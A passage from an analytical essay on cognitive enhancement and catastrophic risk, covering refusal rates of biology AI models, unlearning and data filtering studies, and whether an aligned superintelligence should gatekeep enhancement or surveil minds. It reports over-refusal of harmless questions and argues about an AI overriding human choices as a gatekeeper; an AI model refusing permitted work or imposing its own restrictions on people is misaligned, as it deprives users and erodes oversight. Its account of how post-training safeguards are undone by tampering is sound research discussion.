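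For airborne disease, the case for putting defences before enhancement is currently stronger, because useful measures already exist, many buildings lack them, and no method of strong enhancement works yet. Trials in schools and hospitals could strengthen that case if they showed that clean air and early detection reduce many different infections, and that the main obstacle to adopting them is money. Laboratory studies could also strengthen it if they showed that reasoning ability greatly improves a novice's chances at the hardest tasks, because enhancement would then create many more capable attackers.

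The case for enhancement first would be stronger if well-funded defence programmes kept failing for lack of ideas, or if a shortage of materials continued to stop even the most able attackers. It would also be stronger if the danger were already rising quickly without enhancement, for instance because AI systems let ordinary people do what only specialists could do before. Researchers could also test whether early recipients of enhancement predicted dangers more accurately than other people, deferred to others when they should, and chose to work on defence.

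## Whether general intelligence can be restricted the way dangerous information can

If defences ought to come before enhancement, somebody has to hold enhancement back until they are ready, or else control what enhanced people do with their new ability. Governments and companies already try to keep weapon designs and similar information from people who might misuse it. If they could treat intelligence in the same way, people could become more intelligent without becoming more dangerous. There is a simple argument that they can't:

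1. Dangerous information comes in specific items, such as a weapon design or the genetic sequence of a virus. Someone can identify these items and withhold them while leaving everything else open.
2. General intelligence serves every purpose. The reasoning that explains why a vaccine failed can also explain why an attack failed.
3. An intelligent person can work out some of the withheld items from information that is freely available.
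4. People who think for themselves don't ask anybody for anything, so nobody has a chance to refuse.
5. Once people have become more intelligent, it is hard to make them less so.
6. Therefore a control that filters content has no counterpart for a mind.

The conclusion is only about what people do with intelligence once they have it. Somebody might still control who gets it.

### Refusing a question and preventing a thought

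OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, shows a kind of control that works on an AI adviser but not on a person. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's main model. OpenAI changed only which questions the model answers and who may use it. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent of a set of questions about biological risk and answered 63.3 per cent correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent and answered 78.3 per cent correctly. Both models were right on a little under nine in ten of the questions they answered, so the refusals account for the whole difference in correct answers.

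OpenAI can therefore offer the same abilities with two different limits. A biologist who gained 30 IQ points would have no such setting.

Suppose a student asks an AI adviser a thousand questions while designing a vaccine, and one of the answers would also help somebody make a weapon. The company running the adviser can refuse that question and answer the other 999. It can also review the whole series if a worrying pattern appears. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all monitor how accounts behave and vet people who want more advanced capabilities. These safeguards can't stop the student from working out the same answer alone.

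Companies can lose control of AI models too. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that once a developer has published a model's weights and people have downloaded them, nobody can recall the model. In this respect, a capable model on somebody's own computer is more like that person's own intelligence than like an adviser run by a company.

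Even someone who has worked everything out alone usually needs materials from other people. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Such a company can refuse a dangerous order without knowing how the customer thought of it. Controls on materials could therefore still work as people became more intelligent, even though controls on ideas would weaken.

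### Secrets and rediscovery

Dangerous information is harder to withhold than the argument implies. In Bostrom's easy-nukes story, Szilard fails to keep his secret, but the real Szilard had some success. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists had tested impure graphite, and their programme came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. Withholding this one measurement may have slowed the German programme, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

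Withholding research can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Spies later helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Bostrom writes that without the spies, it would have succeeded within another year or two.

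American law goes unusually far in trying to control such information. Under the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government relied on this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the article together without access to classified documents. By going to court, officials confirmed that he was on the right track. They dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information.

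The born-secret rule comes close to legally restricting what people work out for themselves. But the government could enforce it against Morland only because he tried to publish his conclusions.

The government had already tested how much able outsiders could do without its secrets. In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published material. They produced a credible design but, like the readers who followed up Ted Taylor's hint, they still had no nuclear material.

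Secrecy often delays a discovery rather than preventing it, and enhancement would shorten the delay. Suppose each of the 253,000 people above the threshold model's level of ability could rediscover a secret method, and it would take 40 years on average for one of them to do so. If each has the same small chance every year, raising everybody by 15 points would multiply their number by 43 and cut the average to about 11 months. Real secrets would probably last longer, because experiments take time no matter how many people think about the problem.

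### Sorting dangerous questions from harmless ones

Someone has to recognise information as dangerous before anyone can withhold it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology questions that specialists have sorted into three tiers. SecureBio thinks that AI models should answer questions in the lowest tier for everyone and those in the middle tier for verified researchers, and that companies should restrict the highest tier.

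OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind-6 based on who requests it. According to Infobae, an organisation must show that it has a legitimate life sciences mission, a credible use for the model and control over who can access it. Qualified people must review the results before using them to guide experiments. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, OpenAI argues that trusted access should give an advantage to people who defend against biological threats.

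In practice, the sorting of dangerous questions from harmless ones is still crude. SecureBio found that a model can respond differently to the same questions on different days. In early November, the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, describes a Claude model that refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a stretch of DNA of a given length) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses in the same week.

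Better filters could correct such mistakes, but much knowledge would still be useful and dangerous at once. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, told the Irish Times that the information needed for a biological weapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Computer security has the same problem. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of browser software in 53.5 per cent of attempts in an internal test, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened its limits in response, and acknowledges that this makes the newer model less useful for permitted security work.

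Dangerous information is therefore only partly specific, and controls on it block some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones. The controls can still stop or slow some people because they can be applied to particular questions and accounts.

### Removing knowledge from AI models

If knowledge and ability were fully separable, society could make people more intelligent while keeping certain facts from them. Researchers can test how separable they are in an AI model by trying to remove dangerous knowledge and measuring what ability remains. They can't run the same test on people, because nobody can erase a subject from a person's memory.

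Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker needs but not itself secret. Li and colleagues then trained existing models to lose such knowledge, a process called unlearning. They first measured how a model's internal activity differs when a prompt describes it as a novice in a dangerous subject and when a prompt describes it as an expert. They then adjusted the model to make this total as small as possible:

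total loss = forgetting loss + α × retention loss

The forgetting loss falls as the model's activity on dangerous text moves towards that of a novice. The retention loss rises if the model's activity on ordinary text changes, and α sets the weight of this loss. The table gives the percentage of questions that two models answered correctly before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Dangerous biology | Computer attacks | General knowledge |
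|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Both models lost most of the dangerous knowledge and kept most of their general knowledge. But tests on Zephyr-7B showed that it also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the dangerous ones. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry, because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the models' general abilities.

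Later work showed that methods applied after training tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it, so tampering can bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore removed documents about dangerous biology from the training text and trained fairly small models on the rest from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8 per cent of the total. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They also withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models treated after training.

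This is closer to bringing up a child without access to certain facts. But the filtered models lacked the information only when they had to rely on memory. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage that contained the answer, they could use it. An enhanced person could find many such passages in a library. The study also doesn't show whether a much more capable model would have worked out the missing facts, because these models were too weak to do much reasoning.

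O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents. They don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as a readiness to produce abusive text, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Reasoning ability is probably also hard to filter out, since a model can learn it from mathematics, computer programs and ordinary argument, and removing everything that teaches it would leave very little useful training data.

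### Fields that depend on facts and fields that depend on reasoning

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has tried filtering on a far more capable model. Before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the later stages of training but kept general programming material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Constantin reports that a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 per cent of tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81 per cent, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

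The score rose by about 57 points without the cuts and 48 with them, so the cuts prevented only a sixth of the improvement. This isn't a clean test of whether programming ability is enough for hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 already knew about attacks, and the filter may also have missed some material. Even so, most of the gain apparently came from getting better at programming and at long tasks in general.

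Hacking depends less on withheld facts than biology does. A program contains most of the information needed to find its flaws, so someone who understands code well enough can find flaws that nobody has described. Evolution settled many details of living things that nobody can deduce from general principles, so even the most intelligent people have to read about them or do the experiment. Designing a nuclear bomb is closer to hacking in this respect, as the physicists at Livermore showed.

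The AI studies' results differ partly because the researchers tested their models differently. Li and colleagues tested recall, and by that measure their method also reduced knowledge of computer attacks to near the level of guessing. Moonshot tested whether its model could carry out an attack. Li and colleagues point out that a model could score well on their questions and still lack the reasoning to put the pieces together, which an enhanced person would be unusually good at.

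Rules that name specific tools face the same difficulty. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that in October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with restrictions on AI tools that find software flaws. Officials can write a rule about a product sold for either purpose, but it is much harder to write one for a general programming model that can do the same work, and harder still for a programmer who has become more intelligent.

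If people resemble AI models in this respect, withholding facts would still give some protection against enhanced attackers in biology, but very little in computer security. This is mildly reassuring, because a small group is more likely to kill on the scale of Bostrom's devastation with a biological attack than with a computer attack. But journals have already published a great deal of biology, which can no longer be kept secret, so the facts most worth withholding are those not yet published.

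### Controlling the means of enhancement

Governments could still control enhancement itself. They could license the clinics, drugs or machines that make people more intelligent, just as they control plutonium without trying to control what physicists think about it. How much control they would keep afterwards depends on the method of enhancement.

| Method | When someone could refuse it | What someone could do later |
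|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Before a clinic implants the embryo | Nothing, since the child keeps the ability for life |
| A drug | Each time the person needs another dose | Stop the supply and wait for the effect to fade |
| An implant that relies on remote computers | Before the operation and whenever the implant is in use | Slow, record or cut off the connection |
| An emulated mind on someone else's hardware | Before the scan and whenever the emulation runs | Pause it, slow it down or restore an earlier copy |

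An adult who was selected as an embryo fits the argument best. Officials could have refused the parents permission, but they would have had to decide about 20 years before anyone knew what the child would do with the ability. A government that later changed its mind could stop only future births.

People who take a cognitive enhancement drug need repeat prescriptions, so a supplier could make each one conditional on good conduct. But character tests would miss some of the people most likely to do harm. Stopping the drug would not remove what a person had learned while taking it, including any dangerous method they had worked out. Stockpiles and illegal copies would weaken the supplier's control further.

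The argument is weakest for the implant and the emulation, because they depend on computers that somebody else runs. The implant's company could see what the brain sent to its computers and refuse to process some of it, just as it could refuse to answer a question put to an AI adviser. Such an implant may not count as cognitive enhancement, because part of the ability would belong to the company. The operator of an emulation could go further and restore an earlier copy every night, so that the emulation never remembered what it had worked out the day before.

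But turning a mind off is much cruder than refusing to answer one question. A company that disconnected a biologist's implant would stop the work on vaccines as well as any work on weapons. To block only the dangerous thoughts, it would have to understand them as they occurred. That might be possible in principle for an emulation, since every step takes place in a computer, but nobody knows how to do it. It would also mean monitoring thought, which is far more intrusive than monitoring what people buy or publish. And if somebody copied the emulation onto private hardware, the operator would have no control over the copy, just as a developer has no control over an open model once others download it.

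Restricting the means of enhancement also brings back the problem of restricting information. People can copy the list of numbers in a polygenic score or the formula for a drug, and enhanced researchers might rediscover them. Clinics and operating theatres are easier to license, but patients can travel to a country with looser rules.

Some evasion would be tolerable. If a random 1 per cent of humanity gained 30 points despite a restriction, the threshold model would give about two expected attackers, eight times as many as without enhancement. The number would stay below double only if fewer than one person in 700, about 11 million people worldwide, gained the 30 points. A restriction on a cheap pill might well fail to prevent a doubling, but one on brain surgery would probably prevent it for a long time, unless would-be attackers were especially determined to get the operation.

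### Enhancing only some abilities

Another way to restrict enhancement would be to leave out the abilities that weapon-makers need. A treatment might improve memory for faces, musical skill or the ability to understand other people, but do little for technical reasoning. *HIA and X-risk part 2* defines intelligence broadly enough to include empathy, good judgement and contributing well to a team, so a programme that raised only these would still be intelligence amplification.

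It would be hard to enhance some mental abilities without enhancing others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and a single general factor accounts for roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in scores. The genetic scores for IQ that companies sell reflect this shared factor. Researchers would also find it hard to select for empathy, judgement or wisdom.

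Even a small spillover into technical reasoning would matter. Suppose a treatment raised some harmless ability by the equivalent of 30 points and technical reasoning by only ten. If everybody received it, about 3.4 million people would be above the ability level set in the threshold model, and the expected number of attackers would rise from 0.25 to 3.4. That is far below the 182 expected after a 30-point gain in technical reasoning, but an attack would still be very likely. With a five-point spillover, the expected number of attackers would be about one.

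A treatment that did not enhance technical reasoning would also do little to help the engineers and immunologists who build defences. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in AI models, where removing knowledge of computer security may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving the public a model without this knowledge and approved specialists the complete one. For people, this would mean enhancing the safer abilities widely and restricting the enhancement of technical reasoning, if anyone could separate them.

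Governments could restrict training more easily than ability. Like dangerous information, training is specific enough to control, because officials can list the sensitive subjects and the places that teach them. Since 2007, Britain has required many foreign postgraduates in sensitive scientific subjects to obtain security clearance before starting their studies. An enhanced person without clearance could learn much of the theory from books, but would still need a laboratory to acquire tacit knowledge.

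### Benson-Tilsen's case for general access

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that reserving strong enhancement for selected people is "largely infeasible" and "morally and ethically very fraught", so in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he assumes that everyone will be able to get it. He also makes this assumption because enhancement is easier to defend if only good people receive it, and he wants a stricter test of his view.

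His doubts about feasibility are mostly political. People who couldn't have the treatment would object, and he thinks the resulting conflict would often be justified. Other governments might react badly too. He suggests that a country might pursue advanced AI more urgently if a rival were enhancing its people without sharing the method.

He thinks the case for general access is even stronger for genetic methods. Parents already use embryo screening to lower their children's risk of disease, so society has a legitimate interest in making the technology available to everyone. A ban on selecting for intelligence would have to allow the medical uses, although both rely on the same DNA data. British law already draws such a line by letting clinics test only for approved conditions. This shows that a country can restrict the practice, but not that many countries could keep doing so if the gain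 were 30 IQ points instead of a few.

Withholding a general mental ability on grounds of public safety has an ugly precedent. In 1830 North Carolina made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write, because legislators believed literacy tended to produce "insurrection and rebellion". Several other southern states had similar laws. Historians usually estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of enslaved people could read by 1860, so the laws and the wider system of slavery did hold literacy back, though some people learned in secret. The legislators were protecting their own power over other people and described this as protecting the public. Anyone proposing to restrict intelligence would have to show that the danger was real and that the restriction did not mainly serve those who imposed it.

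Benson-Tilsen allows some exceptions. He doesn't think someone who invents an effective method must share it immediately, and he expects equal access only after the expensive early stages of development. Because his concern is misaligned AI, he doesn't consider a case in which general access would itself make the devastation of civilization likely. In that case, the people left out would have reason to accept the restriction, because it would protect them too.

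Fairness also depends on the kind of restriction. Rationing that gives one group a permanent advantage would be hard to justify to everyone else, and the excluded might become more willing to use violence. A delay for everyone would not create an enhanced elite, although some people would die or grow too old to benefit before it ended. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people accepted that others would be vaccinated before them, partly because they expected their own turn to come within months. A wait for enhancement might last decades, and a promise of eventual access would be much harder to believe.

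## Whether an aligned superintelligence should control access to enhancement

People would more readily believe a promise of eventual access if whoever made it wanted no advantage over them and could judge when the danger had passed. An aligned superintelligence would by definition want no such advantage, and it would probably be a much better judge than any government. How people could check its alignment is a separate problem. If we assume for now that it is aligned, that only one exists, and that it knows how to give every adult another 30 IQ points, it might still have good reason not to do so.

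### The gatekeeper argument

Nobody seems to have published a developed argument that a superintelligence should hold back human enhancement for the sake of safety. Several writers have made related arguments, and the case might be reconstructed like this:

1. If most people soon received strong enhancement, many more of them would be able to devastate civilization, and a few would try.
2. Defences and human judgement would not improve fast enough to make up for this.
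3. Milder measures, such as screening, moral enhancement and policing, would not reduce the danger to an acceptable level.
4. An aligned superintelligence could control who receives enhancement, and when.
5. An agent that cares about humanity will not hand out an ability that makes devastation likely if it can avoid doing so.
6. Therefore it would withhold enhancement, or release it only as fast as the world could safely absorb it.

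A superintelligence would affect the first two premises. If it filled the world with cheap automated laboratories, practical skill would matter less, and a lack of intelligence would more often be what stopped an attacker. But it could also design defences much faster than people can, which would make premise 2 harder to support.

Premise 5 depends on what "aligned" means. Nielsen points out that an entirely obedient superintelligence could do a great deal of damage for a group like Aum Shinrikyo. An obedient machine would also leave decisions about enhancement to its operators. The gatekeeper argument works only if the machine acts for everybody's good and can refuse requests.

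The closest published proposal is the "AI Nanny" that AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance, and in control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create much more powerful AI safely, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary.

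His argument also has five premises. The first four are that nobody can halt technological progress, that progress lets people do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources, that people are becoming less able to monitor this progress, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely transform the world. The fifth is a value judgement that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable. A later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would prevent the transformation forever.

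Goertzel wants to restrain technologies, not people's minds, and he hopes that he and others will eventually enhance themselves enormously. But his proposed AI Nanny would have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, which might include mass enhancement.

Huw Price and Karina Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, explain why an aligned AI might end up policing people. People do badly by the standards they want machines to meet, so a safe machine would have to be ethically better than its makers. It would then discourage behaviour that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group. Price and Vold worry that people who rely on such "moral guides and gatekeepers" may lose their autonomy and live in a "well-curated moral zoo" with fences they don't notice. But they say that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when societies gave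 up slavery and child labour.

Withholding enhancement is harder to justify than those examples. Unlike keeping slaves, becoming more intelligent wrongs nobody, so a gatekeeper would restrict billions of harmless people because of what a few might do. Stopping only the destructive acts is much closer to what Price and Vold call progress.

### Five policies

A superintelligence that took the danger seriously would have at least five options, some of which it could combine.

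| Policy | What people could have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold from everybody | Their present abilities | Gives up every benefit and leaves the existing danger |
| Pace | A level that rises for everybody in steps | Each step has to be shown to be safe |
| Grant on conditions | Enhancement if they pass tests or accept treatment | A few dangerous people may pass |
| Enhance freely and intercept destructive acts | Whatever they ask for | Interception has to work almost every time |
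| Build defences first | Nothing until the defences are ready, then full access | Some weapons may have no defence |

Withholding enhancement would not make the world safe. In the threshold model, there is a 22 per cent chance of at least one attacker even among people of present ability. A superintelligence that withheld enhancement would therefore still have reason to build defences, and good defences would weaken its reason for withholding enhancement.

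Conditions on access to enhancement might work better if a superintelligence applied them than if a government did. After a gain of 30 points, making an attack unlikely would require detecting about 99.94 per cent of would-be attackers, which human examiners could hardly hope to do. A machine that understood people far better might manage it for adults, but it could not examine the character of an embryo.

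Building defences first seems the least objectionable policy, since defences also protect people against natural pandemics and present-day attackers. But Nielsen suggests there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely difficult to defend against no matter what other technology existed. His extreme example, which he considers implausible, is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He takes more seriously the possibility of tiny self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. If a dominant recipe exists and only very intelligent people could find it, waiting for a defence would mean withholding enhancement forever.

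### The High-tech Panopticon and the God Machine

Interception would leave people free to become as intelligent as they liked, and stop them only when they tried to use their intelligence for mass destruction. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon illustrates how this might work. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a deliberately Orwellian name. The tag has cameras and microphones that record in all directions, and AI software interprets the wearer's movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the recording. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or the police.

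Bostrom calculates that a surveillance system costing about 140 dollars per person per year could cover everyone on Earth for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The number of false alarms might be manageable too. If the software wrongly flagged each person once every ten years, there would be about 2.2 million false alarms a day, which about 44,000 officers could handle if each reviewed 50 a day.

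According to Bostrom, how well such a system works depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can tell them apart from innocent behaviour. Enhancement would make it much harder for human officers and laboratory inspectors to tell the two apart. A superintelligence in the officer's place could understand what an enhanced biologist was doing.

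Rakić and Ćirković reject the God Machine, an imaginary computer that monitors decisions instead of actions. *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) introduced it, and *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes it again in reply to Harris. The machine monitors everybody's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when somebody is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grossly immoral act such as murder or torture. The person then changes their mind or forgets the idea.

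The God Machine allows petty theft and tax evasion. Persson and Savulescu regard any interference with freedom as bad in itself, so they think it is justified only if it prevents something worse. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their argument that preventing serious crimes meets this standard because the law already forbids these crimes and the machine would only make them impossible. They think any loss of freedom would matter less than the absence of victims.

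Their 2016 article adds that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine blocks. But some acts, such as killing innocent people, would have to stay blocked forever, and the machine would interfere with members of the assembly who were about to decide to allow them. The machine would clearly be policing human values, although on a matter on which nearly everybody agrees.

A superintelligence guarding against the dangers of enhancement would need to block far fewer acts than Persson and Savulescu's God Machine, only those that could kill enormous numbers of people. It also wouldn't need to stop anyone from thinking about weapons, which is where attempts to filter what a mind works out go wrong. Like the God Machine, it could block the decision to act on an idea instead.

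Harris objects in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong, rather than merely happening to do no evil. Persson and Savulescu accept that blocking bad decisions is not moral enhancement. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that people prevented from acting on immoral motives may still have them. This hardly matters for preventing catastrophe while the machine works. But if it failed, just as many people would want to commit mass murder as before, and they would be far more capable.

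In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky described a policy of free enhancement with interception. His "Sysop" is a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. An ordinary operating system lets a program write to its own memory but not to another program's. In the same way, the Sysop would be "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do whatever the inhabitants asked, even upgrading them to superintelligence.

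### If it can control enhancement, it can stop attacks

Premises 3 and 4 of the gatekeeper argument are hard to reconcile. To keep enhancement from everybody, a superintelligence would have to find secret clinics and stop government programmes for as long as the restriction lasted. A world in which it could do this would have effective preventive policing and global governance. That world would have left the semi-anarchic default condition, so Bostrom's prediction of devastation would no longer apply. It seems the superintelligence could instead stop attacks directly and let people become as intelligent as they wished.

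Bostrom's conclusion supports this objection. He thinks surveillance and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue developing technology, even if his hypothesis is true. He defines technology broadly enough to include enhancement.

A superintelligence's control over enhancement might not feel oppressive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares a superintelligence to physics, which people obey in every detail without feeling coerced. If a dangerous reaction never worked, nobody would have to be arrested for attempting it. The comparison leaves out the important fact that nobody chose the laws of physics or can change them.

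Controlling enhancement is probably much easier than stopping attacks, though the objection assumes the two are about equally difficult. If only the superintelligence knows how to enhance people, it can control access by keeping the method secret. It would need to police people only once human researchers came close to discovering a method of their own.

A restriction on enhancement can also tolerate many more failures than interception can. In the threshold model, about 11 million people could evade the restriction and gain 30 points before the expected number of attackers doubled. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 10 per cent with 182 expected attackers, interception could miss only about one in 1,700. A superintelligence might therefore manage to restrict enhancement long before it could reliably stop attacks. That gives it a reason to delay enhancement while it improves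 interception, but not to withhold it permanently.

### The parity problem

A defender of the gatekeeper argument can reply that interception works only while the superintelligence is much more capable than the people it watches. As people approach its level, they become better at hiding their plans and finding attacks it has not foreseen. If it let them enhance themselves to its own level, it could no longer count on stopping them.

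Goertzel was asked how his Nanny could recognise a new technology more intelligent than itself in time to stop it. He compared the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. This answer works only while humans remain far less intelligent than the Nanny. Cognitive enhancement would narrow that gap, because Goertzel's Nanny has a strong inhibition against rapidly increasing its own intelligence.

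As the gap narrowed and interception became more difficult, the number of attackers would also rise, so the watcher would have to be more reliable. Without enhancement, the watcher could miss about four attackers in ten and still keep the chance of a successful attack below 10 per cent. After a gain of 30 points, it could miss only one in 1,700. If all eight billion people could use the weapon, the expected number of attackers would be 8,000, and the watcher could miss only one in 76,000.

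This is a serious problem for the Sysop, which would turn people into superintelligences on request. It is a much weaker objection to a gain of 30 or even 50 IQ points, which would raise an average person only to the level of very able people today. A machine as far above humans as humans are above apes would still have an enormous advantage over people enhanced by that amount.

A superintelligence that monitors enhanced people could also improve. Price and Vold observe that a human brain runs slowly, uses about as much power as a light bulb, and has to fit through a birth canal. Machines have none of these limits, and human brains may be extremely far from the physical limits of thought. An enhanced biological brain would still have most of the limits Price and Vold describe, so a superintelligence that was free to grow could stay ahead of enhanced people. People who became emulations running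 on fast computers could catch up with it more easily.

Whether an aligned superintelligence would be allowed to become more intelligent is a political question. OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence relative to human capabilities would let the machine become more intelligent as people did. This might keep it ahead of them, though only slightly if the limit were strict. A fixed limit on the machine would eventually require a limit on human enhancement too, if the machine still had to protect people from one another.

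### Acts too quick to stop

Some acts might happen too quickly for anybody to stop. Opening a container of a deadly pathogen takes about a second, but growing the pathogen takes much longer, and an observer could intervene at any time during the preparations. Attacks would escape the observer only if they were prepared almost entirely by thinking.

Enhancement could let more attacks go unnoticed by shortening the part that an observer can see. Suppose an observer has a 20 per cent chance each month of recognising what an attacker is doing in the laboratory. If the attacker needs two years of trial and error, the chance of going unnoticed is 0.8 to the power of 24, or about 0.5 per cent. If an enhanced attacker can solve most of the problems mentally and needs only three months of laboratory work, the chance rises to 51 per cent.

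A superintelligence could respond by watching materials more closely than people. For instance, DNA-making machines could check every order, no matter how quickly the customer had designed it. This would not work against weapons like Bostrom's easy nukes, which anyone could quickly assemble from common materials. The Panopticon would probably be too slow to stop such weapons, and only something like the God Machine could intervene early enough.

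Withholding enhancement would help against such a weapon only if it were hard to think of. Once somebody had published the method, people of ordinary ability could use it too. So the reply about quick acts is sound, but it applies only to a narrow class of weapons, which take great intelligence to discover or use but few materials and hardly any visible preparation. Nobody knows whether any such weapon could devastate civilization. If one could, a superintelligence would be more likely than people to find out, and could base its policy on what it found.

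### Constant monitoring or slower enhancement

Even reliable interception might be worse than waiting. Bostrom warns that if people believe everything they do is recorded, they may become guarded and conventional, and that those with unpopular beliefs could no longer remain anonymous. He adds that a powerful surveillance system could help despots stay in power.

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that interception could make people unfree even if it never affected them. He borrows an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave with a kind master may be able to do whatever he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time. Sparrow thinks the God Machine dominates people in the same way, since it could control any of their motives.

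This objection also applies to a superintelligence that controls access to enhancement. If it could prevent enhancement everywhere, it would have great power over people, whether or not it used that power. If having such power is enough for domination, slowing enhancement would not end the domination. Sparrow's argument is a better reason not to give a machine this power than a reason for the machine to use it in a particular way.

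The policies still differ in how much surveillance they would require. A gatekeeper could restrict enhancement by watching clinics and the suppliers of specialised equipment, and it could tolerate some evasion. The Panopticon would have to watch everyone at home, and the God Machine would have to read everyone's mind. Persson and Savulescu answer the worry about privacy by pointing out that billions of people are comfortable believing that an all-knowing God observes their thoughts. But those people also believe that God is perfectly good, and the God Machine, unlike God, would be something people had to decide whether to build.

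Bostrom suggests only "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear the tags. A superintelligence could adapt this idea by monitoring only the people who chose strong enhancement. They would accept closer observation in return for greater ability, and anyone who valued privacy more could decline both. But if enhanced people took all the best jobs, others might feel they had no real choice, and eventually almost everybody would be monitored.

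Another option is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom considers this because such a system would take years to build, whereas a new vulnerability might give only hours or days of warning. He proposes requiring several independent parties to agree before anybody could use it, and letting each see only the information it needed. Even on standby, the system would make oppression easier if the wrong people gained control of it.

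The best reason to prefer slower enhancement is that a lapse in restriction would be less dangerous than a lapse in interception. If everybody had gained 30 points and interception then stopped working for a year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 97 per cent, on the earlier assumption that each able person has a one-in-50-million chance of acting in any year. If a restriction on enhancement lapsed for a year, very few people could become enhanced and prepare an attack in that time, so the chance would stay close to the 0.5 per cent that people of ordinary ability already present.

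This suggests an aligned superintelligence shouldn't rely on interception alone, however good its record. Defences that don't depend on the superintelligence, such as air filters and stocks of medicine, would keep working if it failed. Once these defences were strong enough, it could allow enhancement with much less monitoring.

### Raising the permitted level in steps

A policy of pacing could tie the permitted gain directly to the strength of such defences. Suppose the superintelligence offers everybody the same gain and raises it in steps. It allows each step only if the expected number of successful attacks stays at 0.25, the threshold model's number for people of present ability without new defences. Then:

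share of attacks that defences must stop = 1 − 0.25 ÷ expected attackers

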